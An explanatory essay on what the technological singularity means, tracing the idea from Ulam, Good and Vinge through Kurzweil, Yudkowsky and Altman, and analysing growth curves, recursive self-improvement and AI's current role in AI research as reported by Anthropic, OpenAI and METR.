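# The technological singularity: what the concept means and why it cannot be modelled like an ordinary technology project

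## What is the question, and which ideas does it rest on?

The term "technological singularity" refers to several related ideas about what happens when technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), begins to speed up its own improvement. Writers disagree about exactly what the term covers, but nearly all start from the observation that people can use AI to build better AI.

An AI system can help build its successor, and a better successor can help more. Where this effect is strong, the speed of the work depends on how far the work has already come, so nobody can calculate a completion date by dividing the remaining work by a fixed rate. Most engineering projects have no such feedback loop. A half-finished bridge may support a crane, but people still have to design and build the rest, so they can estimate an opening date from the work left and the number of crews.

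By December 2026, AI's help with AI research is substantial but incomplete. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still gave the high-level instructions and supervised, and no part of the work that Anthropic measured ran without them, as Yang explains in *Claude Already "Leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D Work*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

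*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. If this is even roughly right, it matters a good deal whether the usual way of forecasting a technology works for AI.

### How an AI system gets better

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the model does well at predicting text and solving problems. Making a better model starts with an idea, such as a new way to arrange the network or choose its training data. Researchers turn the idea into code and run small experiments to see whether it helps. If it does, the company builds it into a full training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Staff then test the new model for skill and dangerous behaviour,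 and managers decide whether to release it. Every step after the first idea uses compute, the computing power that companies need to train AI, run it and test research ideas.

AI has advanced furthest in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. But that share is a poor guide to how difficult the tasks were. OpenAI has published success rates for its own agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a model after it has been trained.

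Experiments with a fixed goal are close behind. Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison with a person is more informative than the number 52.

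Anthropic also let a group of agents run a whole research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The record on more ordinary work is mixed. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

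In training and testing, AI is better at monitoring than at designing. The same OpenAI agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did speak of "signs of life", according to Globaia's summary of the assessment. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also asked models to invent new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

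People keep their clearest advantage in choosing what to try. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real work sessions at which a researcher had gone off on a detour, selecting them because the person's choice left room for improvement. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the person's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is good evidence that one model improved on another, but these results are weak evidence of anything else, including that models have better judgement than researchers.

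OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Staff still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Compute is a different sort of constraint, because better ideas do not supply more chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's overall capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it. A method that gets the same result from half the compute therefore helps as much as doubling the compute. Researchers find such methods by running experiments, which also need compute, so speeding up the researchers helps less than one might expect. On Cotra's simplest assumption,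 that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to work four times as fast to find improvements twice as fast.

AI can loosen this constraint as well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, lists feedback loops through which AI could improve AI, including better chip designs, better tools for making chips and cheaper training. One cycle may take months or years.

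### Three shapes of growth

Suppose some measure of AI capability is 0.1 in year 0 and 0.2 in year 5. Many curves pass through those two points, and three simple ones are enough to show why the choice of curve matters.

| Year | Linear (adds 0.02 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 5 years) | Towards an asymptote, 1/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
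| 9 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | no value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, here about 15% a year, so the yearly additions keep getting bigger while the doubling time stays at five years. In the last column the percentage rises too, from a rate of 10% a year at the start to 20% in year 5 and 100% in year 9. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the one after that a year and a quarter. Because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on never adds up to more than 10, infinitely many doublings fit in before year 10. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply beside a vertical line at year 10, called a vertical asymptote, and never touches it.

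The three differ in how the speed of growth depends on the level already reached. Linear growth has a constant speed, and exponential growth has a speed proportional to the level, A. For 1/(10 − t), the speed is A², so doubling the level quadruples the speed. Forethought puts all three into one family, in which the speed is a constant times A raised to some power. A power of 0 gives a straight line, a power of 1 gives an exponential, and any power above 1, even 1.01, gives an asymptote at a finite date.

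The shape also depends on the choice of measure. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so equal steps in rating multiply a program's odds of beating a given opponent by equal factors. Forethought points out that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. A claim that AI is improving "exponentially" therefore means little unless the measure is stated.

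### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/(10 − t) has one at t = 10, where the formula divides by zero. After that point the function has values again, but they are useless as a forecast of capability, because the value for year 11 is minus 1.

Singularities also appear in the equations of physics. The best-known example is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density. Physicists commonly take such a result as a sign that the theory no longer applies and that some behaviour it leaves out must take over. Forethought recommends interpreting infinities in models of AI the same way, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real capability to become infinite. A curve with a vertical asymptote might still describe a long stretch of progress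 better than an exponential does, before some limit turns it into an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Exponential models also break down eventually, as when a population of animals grows exponentially for a while and then runs short of food.

Futurists took the word "singularity" from mathematics and applied it to various turning points in the history of technology, often, in Forethought's view, with an almost mystical undertone. Their usage lost sight of the fact that a mathematical singularity is a property of an equation, and whether it corresponds to anything in the world depends on how long the equation stays accurate.

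### What a forecasting model is

A forecasting model is a set of assumptions, usually written as equations, that turns current observations into a claim about the future. The forecaster first chooses the form of the equations, which determines which quantities depend on which, and then uses data to set the constants. If the equations do not allow progress to affect its own speed, no amount of data will add that effect.

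Suppose the bridge has to be 1,000 metres long and the crew built 100 metres in the first year. A project model divides a fixed amount of remaining work by a rate set from outside. At 100 metres a year, the remaining 900 metres take nine more years, for a total of ten. The rate may change, because the owner may hire a second crew, but it doesn't depend on how much of the bridge is finished. In a feedback model, the rate depends on the level already reached. If every finished 100 metres raised the crew's speed by 10%, the whole bridge would take about 6.8 years. Feedback can also slow the work, as it does in research when people solve the easy problems first. If each 100 metres took 10% longer than the last, the bridge would take about 15.9 years.

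After one year, all three forecasters have the same record. After two years, the bridge would be 211, 200 or 191 metres long, depending on the forecast, and one bad winter could hide the difference. More data would eventually distinguish the forecasts, but by then a fair part of the bridge would already be built.

The project model could still work for AI. If the feedback loop is weak, or if something outside it, such as the supply of chips, sets the pace, then dividing the amount of work by the rate of progress will give nearly the right answer with fewer assumptions. The feedback model needs an extra number, the strength of the loop, and a small error in that number compounds with every turn. Both kinds of forecast also require an estimate of the total work. A bridge is finished when it reaches the far bank, but it is not obvious what would count as finished for AI.

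The question is whether people can forecast the technological singularity, in any of its senses, as a project with a scope, a workforce and a completion date, and if not, what kind of model they should use instead.

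## What have its proponents meant by "the singularity"?

Anyone who forecasts the singularity first has to define it. Writers have used the word for a turning point in human affairs, a limit on prediction, a date taken from a chart of computer prices, and a merger of human brains with machines. The intelligence explosion, the idea with the clearest mechanism, first appeared in print without the word "singularity".

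### Von Neumann and Good

The usual starting point is *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article about a mathematician who helped found game theory and computing. Ulam recalls a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the ever-accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

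That one sentence is all Ulam wrote on the subject, and he doesn't say which of the two men chose the word. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil later presented the sentence as a direct quotation from von Neumann in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Ulam didn't mention thinking machines either. Just before the sentence, he quotes von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". To a mathematician, an essential singularity is a point near which a function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value. Ulam may have meant something that exact, or he may just have liked the phrase.

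The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the concept in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

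Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine has to beat everyone at everything to count as ultraintelligent, but the argument relies only on its ability to design machines. A system that was better than any person at designing AI but poor at law or poetry would not be ultraintelligent, yet it might still start an intelligence explosion. This matters more now than it did in 1965 because AI has advanced unevenly and is much better at coding than at choosing what to research.

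The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so Good's date was wrong. This does not refute his main claim, because that claim is only that such a machine, if it exists, can design a better one. Nobody can test the claim until somebody builds the machine.

### Vinge and the limit on prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, linked the word to superhuman intelligence. The entry for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In it he complained, partly as a novelist, that he could not extrapolate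 realistically to an interstellar future if people were about to create intelligences greater than their own. He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed an intervening nuclear war to slow progress enough for readers to understand the world.

Vinge set out the idea more fully ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He wrote that the change would come from using technology to create entities with greater than human intelligence. Such entities would speed up progress, and Vinge saw no reason why that progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. He compared this with the rise of humankind. Other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge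 argued that minds able to run the same trials at much higher speeds would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

None of this has to involve AI. Vinge listed four routes:

- a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- a large computer network that wakes up together with its users
- a connection between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman
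- biological improvement of the human brain

Vinge expected the middle two, which he called intelligence amplification, to be much easier than pure AI, and thought the Internet might reach superhuman intelligence first. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. Since he did not think the singularity had happened by 1993, he must have meant something beyond that. He called it "strong superhumanity", meaning more than an ordinary mind running quickly. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. But he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

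Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and acknowledged that relying on it could badly mislead him. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants expected hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which might leave computers short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity. Hardware improvement would instead level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

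Vinge chose the word "singularity" because the event is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He was less consistent about how much people could still know beyond that point. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in a collection of predictions at Elon University, he described things as "completely unknowable beyond that point". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) claimed only that what comes afterwards is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He added in the same notes that nothing has to become infinite at a singularity. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he said that later events would be as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

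The absolute version is hard to defend, and Vinge didn't keep to it. In his 1993 paper he predicts that strongly superhuman minds will communicate at widely varying bandwidths, and considers what happens when they copy and merge pieces of themselves. The weaker version seems about right, and it still makes planning difficult, because a plan needs some description of the end state. It doesn't rule out dating the event, so Vinge could consistently give a range of years for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and also say that he couldn't see past it.

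Vinge was less definite about how long the event would last. In his 2005 talk, he distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs, meaning slow and fast passages from roughly human to far greater intelligence. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might never agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He saw reasons to think a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one.

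He also described what failure would look like. In the 2005 talk, he proposed a mock law under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. Every doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in software. In the 2007 talk, he listed symptoms of failure: writing software remains a job for software engineers, large automation projects fail spectacularly, and demand for better chips disappears because nobody can use them. He imagined elderly nerds in retirement homes in 2040, wandering around asking where the singularity is. The first symptom is hard to find at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the new code. That counts against this particular kind of failure, but leaves open whether anything superhuman will follow.

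### Kurzweil and the year 2045

Kurzweil based his argument on a trend he called the law of accelerating returns. He held that an evolutionary process, including technology, uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. In his view, each technology eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another way of computing to continue the trend. This makes the law hard to refute, because any slowdown can be explained as the gap between one technology and the next.

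Kurzweil defined the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In the same essay he conceded that there is no mathematical rupture, because growth rates stay finite and the curve only looks vertical to people who cannot keep up with it. A critical account, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), explains the name as referring to a rate of progress that shoots off towards infinity. That is a fair account of the metaphor, but Kurzweil's own curves have no mathematical singularity. An exponential has a finite value on every date. His "double exponential" grows faster, because its growth rate itself grows exponentially, but it also stays finite on every date.

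He predicts that the twenty-first century will contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles every decade, and we count each decade at the rate reached at its end, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. Nobody can check either number, because there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress.

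The date of 2045 comes from a more concrete calculation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a group that researches the future of AI, reconstructs it from Kurzweil's 2005 book:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That makes a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second and match the whole human race.
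3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by itself. A year's new machines will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil put the singularity at the third step because he thought the second would not expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts was puzzled that doubling humanity's brainpower in a single year would not be disruptive enough, though it thought a billionfold increase might make sense as an upper limit, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. Kurzweil's calculation also counts only hardware. He agreed that software mattered more, but expected it to arrive in time because knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially too.

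The date is also very sensitive to the growth rate. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings. In the questions and answers published with *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that computing power per dollar doubles about every year, and at that pace the third step would fall in the early 2060s. Reaching it by 2045 would require the doubling time to shrink to roughly six months. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. That is about 13.5 doublings in some 18 years, or one every 16 months. On Kurzweil's own figures, then, growth had been slower than yearly doubling, although meeting his date required it to be faster and he wrote that "we have kept on schedule". Higher spending could make up part of the difference.

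It is also not obvious what the schedule is for. In the questions and answers from 2005, Kurzweil is asked whether an intimate merger between people and their technology is the singularity, and he replies that it is "just the precursor". The singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so fast that people without enhancements can no longer follow technical progress. In 2024 he keeps the same year but writes that by the singularity he means the merger itself, in which nanotechnology connects human brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and people merge with AI. In a magazine article, *Reinventing humanity*, he calls the singularity a "future period".

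Kurzweil told those who doubted that technical progress could be forecast that the overall trend was predictable, even though nobody could predict a specific project or which company or design would win. He compared this to the way physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing the path of any molecule. The comparison helps to explain why hardware prices have followed fairly smooth curves, but it works less well for an intelligence explosion. Under Kurzweil's own law, each stage of technology improves the process that produces the next, and nothing comparable happens to the molecules in a gas.

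### Three schools

By 2007 people were using "the singularity" for all of these ideas at once. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that the ideas had become "Singularity paste" and divided them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

Kurzweil's school is called accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

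Vinge's version of the singularity is the event horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole, past which nobody outside can see. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind, and far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist, just as a person could not know what move the chess computer Deep Blue would make without playing as well as it did.

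Yudkowsky placed Good and himself in the third school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that intelligence rises rapidly to superintelligence before it meets any physical limit. Yudkowsky defined superintelligence as minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones.

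The three core claims are compatible, since change can accelerate, bring about smarter minds and become very strange in the same future. The strong claims, however, tend to contradict one another. To see how, suppose that computers double in power every year and that smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2030. What will computers be like in 2040?

Someone who trusts the smooth curve will answer that they will be about 1,000 times as powerful in 2040 as in 2030, because ten yearly doublings make 1,024. A strict believer in the event horizon has to reject any answer, because the outcome depends on what minds smarter than ours will decide to do. A believer in the intelligence explosion will reject the figure as too low, because the yearly doubling reflected the pace of human engineers. If the AI systems that replace those engineers work ten times as fast and nothing else holds them up, there will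 be ten doublings in 2031 alone.

Kurzweil's essay predicts that by the end of this century nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. This extends a curve from the human era more than half a century past the point at which Vinge thought models fail. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2099. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. Anyone who expects a rapid surge to superintelligence is predicting what will happen after smarter-than-human minds arrive, and the strong event-horizon view is that nobody can predict this.

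The strong event-horizon claim looks like the weakest of the three. A chess player who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still be fairly sure of losing. Similarly, being unable to predict a smarter mind's particular choices doesn't mean that people can predict nothing about the results. The choice between the other two claims depends on evidence about feedback. It matters most for forecasting because it determines whether a growth rate measured while people did the research still applies once machines do it.

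Yudkowsky dismissed other meanings of the term. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He objected that this definition came with no argument for why such a moment would matter. He was more dismissive of the popular idea that some unspecified huge thing is going to happen and that the people who expect it are a religious cult.

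### The word in 2025 and 2026

Recent users of the word have tended to put the singularity in the present. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. But the essay is much closer to Kurzweil than to Vinge. Altman described progress as one smooth curve, which looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and wrote that people get used to each wonder as it arrives. He also predicted what life would be like beyond the supposed horizon, which Vinge thought impossible to know. His forecasts included robots that do real-world tasks, perhaps in 2027, and people in the 2030s who still love their families and swim in lakes.

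Altman invoked the intelligence explosion by describing researchers' use of AI as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. His short essay thus combines an image from one school, a curve from another and a mechanism from the third. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted that "we have entered the Singularity".

Whether such claims are true depends almost entirely on the definition. If the singularity is a long stretch of accelerating change, it has certainly begun, and Kurzweil would say it began with the first cells. If it is an intelligence explosion, the relevant evidence includes findings from Anthropic and METR, which show AI speeding up research that people still direct. Vinge's definition requires someone to have created an intelligence that surpasses humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", as his 2007 talk puts it, and nobody has shown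 a system that does.

### Four questions for each definition

The differences are easier to see if each definition has to answer the same questions.

| Definition | Moment, period or end state? | Does it require AI? | Date | What would show that it had not happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam, 1958 | A point that history seems to approach | No | None | No test given |
| Good, 1965 | The start of a process | Yes | Probably before 2001 | No ultraintelligent machine, or one that cannot design a better machine |
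| Vinge, 1993 | An event, which could take hours or years | No | 2005 to 2030 | No superhuman intelligence by any route |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A threshold in the pace of change | Yes | 2045 | People without enhancements can still follow technical progress |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | A merger, reached gradually | Yes | Around 2045 | Human brains still work without a direct link to AI |
| Altman, 2025 | A process already under way | Yes | Begun by June 2025 | No test given |

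Most of the answers in the last column can only show that the singularity has not happened yet. If 2030 ends without a superhuman intelligence, Vinge's range will have been wrong, as Good's was, but people can go on expecting the singularity indefinitely. The claims that it has begun have the opposite weakness, because they state no starting condition and so allow anyone to say that it started at any time.

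None of the definitions in the table includes a full specification or names anyone to judge whether it has been met. A bridge contract gives the length of the bridge and the load it must carry, and names someone to inspect and accept the work. If the bridge is late, everyone can see that it isn't there. Good required a machine to surpass "all the intellectual activities" of any person, but he didn't list those activities or set a pass mark. Vinge could not have written a full specification even in principle, because he held that people cannot describe what lies beyond the event.

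Kurzweil came closest to a measurable definition in 2005, when he gave a figure for the computing capacity that the world would add in a single year. That figure could be checked, but the world might build all that hardware and lack the software to make it intelligent, or be profoundly transformed with only a small fraction of it. The merger of humans and computers in his 2024 book sounds more like a product, and engineers could certainly set out to build a link between brains and computers. But there is no agreement on how many people would have to use one, or how much of their thinking it would have to do, for the singularity to have happened.

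A defender of the project model can reasonably reply that a forecaster doesn't need everyone's agreement to choose one condition, define it precisely and estimate when someone will meet it. Good's machine would be a usable milestone once somebody had listed the activities it must cover, and so would the narrower condition of an AI that designs AI better than any person. But Good expected the explosion to start once such a machine existed, so on his account neither milestone would mark the end of the process.

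## When is self-improvement recursive, and how does that differ from gradual progress?

I. J. Good expected that machines designing better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", which people often contrast with "gradual progress". That contrast combines three questions whose answers can vary almost independently: who does the research, whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps, and whether the pace of improvement is steady or rising.

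Progress can jump without recursion, as it did in computer chess. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By that measure, the record for chess programs jumped by a little over five years in 2007. The jump was not recursive because people wrote those programs, and playing chess well does not enable a program to write its successor.

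Recursion can also occur without an obvious jump. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, each trip round the loop makes the sound louder. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the volume climbs in steps. With 30 metres between microphone and speaker, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and at shorter distances people often hear a smooth rise. The steps in AI may take months, but a long series of small ones would still look gradual on a graph. AI Impacts accepts that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

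The pace of progress is a separate matter. People can speed up progress without AI by training more researchers every year. AI could also do all the research while progress stayed steady or slowed, if the remaining problems got harder at least as quickly as the AI got better.

Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of researcher Tom Davidson's model, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. In Davidson's model, AI progresses without a jump from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

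### Improving, and improving at improving

A chess program that practises gets better at chess. If it also discovered better ways to practise, it would learn more from each hour than before. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with making this the defining feature of recursive self-improvement, which requires a system to improve its capacity to improve as well as its performance at some task.

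*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), which Zhang and colleagues summarise, turned the distinction into a scale. The lowest level is software that changes its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance but leaves the method of improvement fixed, so the gains shrink. Strong recursive self-improvement also improves the method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody has convincingly deployed a system of the strong kind. When language models criticise and rewrite their own answers, for example, the benefit runs out after a few rounds.

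Ord uses the term much more widely, to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where an AI builds an entirely new system instead of editing itself. The result can be an explosion, progress at only a multiple of the old speed, or a few gains that soon stop. The programmer Willison (2026) also describes recursive self-improvement broadly on his blog, as AI systems helping to train their successors.

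Anthropic and OpenAI are already practising recursive self-improvement in the wide sense, though no single model is doing so in Yampolskiy's strong sense. A company can therefore truthfully announce that recursive self-improvement has begun, and its audience can wrongly conclude that an intelligence explosion has begun too. The wide sense is still better for forecasting, because AI's share of the research has risen gradually and there is no natural place to draw a line. But the label doesn't indicate how fast AI is improving. Even complete automation would only mean that AI does all the research, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

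### Compilers and chips

One objection to counting partial automation as recursive self-improvement is that computing would then have been recursive for decades. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and programmers use compilers to build better compilers. Engineers also design new chips on computers that run on older chips, but neither process has led to runaway improvement.

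*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the difference with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there, though he thinks he has discovered compound growth. To get compound growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the interest. A compiler that optimises its own code similarly gets faster only once, because the faster compiler still makes the same choices, so compiling itself again brings no further speedup.

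Chip design is less clear-cut, so Yudkowsky proposed a test that changes the level of the technology and looks at what happens to its rate of improvement. If Intel's engineers in 2008 had been forced to use computers from 1998, he guessed that the time for chips to double in power would have risen from 18 months to about 19. With computers from 2018, he guessed it would have fallen to about 17. He compared this with imaginary researchers who are software running on the chips they design. If they received chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would work 64 times as fast.

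One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would have linked up more of the old machines, though he admitted that he had no inside knowledge. His numbers are guesses, but the test is a good one, and we can apply it to AI companies by asking how much their research would slow down if they lost their current models. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, the loop is much stronger than the one Yudkowsky imagined at Intel. The objection that such loops are old is correct, but it doesn't show that they are all weak.

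### A speed-up and a change of shape

In the comments on the same post, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that a loop in which each factor boosts the next does not have to produce accelerating growth. A strong loop can just make everything faster by a fixed amount.

Suppose that capability would follow some curve A(t) if people worked alone, where t is the number of years from now. If AI makes the whole process faster by a constant factor of ten, the new curve is A(10t), and capability reaches in one year the level that people would have reached in ten. Exponential growth is still exponential and linear growth is still linear, but each is ten times as fast. For example, if capability would have doubled every five years, it now doubles every six months, and that doubling time stays the same.

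A decade of progress every year would be extraordinary to live through, and it would fulfil MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction of decades compressed into years even without an explosion. The project model would still work, because a forecaster could divide the remaining work by ten times the old rate.

The shape changes only if the multiplier itself depends on the capability already reached. Suppose it starts at ten and doubles after every decade's worth of progress. The first decade's worth takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months. All the later ones, however many, would fit within two years of the start.

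The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. A tenfold speed-up arrives gradually, and progress accelerates while the multiplier climbs from one to ten. If the multiplier then stays at ten, the acceleration stops. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is consistent with either case. Repeated measurements would help, but a forecaster would also need a reason to expect the multiplier to keep rising.

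### The threshold

One such reason would be that improvements lead to further improvements faster than they use up the easy ones. Suppose that one improvement to an AI system makes research easier, and so leads to another 0.9 times as large in the next cycle. If this ratio holds, the following cycles add 0.81, then 0.729, and so on. The total, including the original, approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the original improvement and never exceeds it. If the ratio is 1.1 instead, each improvement is larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

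| Contributions counted, including the original | Total with a gain of 0.9 | Total with a gain of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,163.9 |

The figure of 10 is the eventual total effect of a single improvement. People and AI can keep making new improvements, so capability may still rise quickly when the gain is below 1.

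Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what determines which side of 1 a research system is on. His measure, the recursive reproduction number, is R = χa/σ, where:

- a is how much a small rise in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way
- χ is the share of that gain which survives testing, training and deployment
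- σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises

Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2. If half of the potential gain gets through, R is 0.75, and the effects of an improvement fade from cycle to cycle. If the company then reorganises its testing so that 80% gets through, R rises to 1.2 and the effects compound, even though the models are no more intelligent. This is why Burtsev places the transition at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence. The boundary depends on the whole research system, including its staff, and R can exceed 1 while they still work there.

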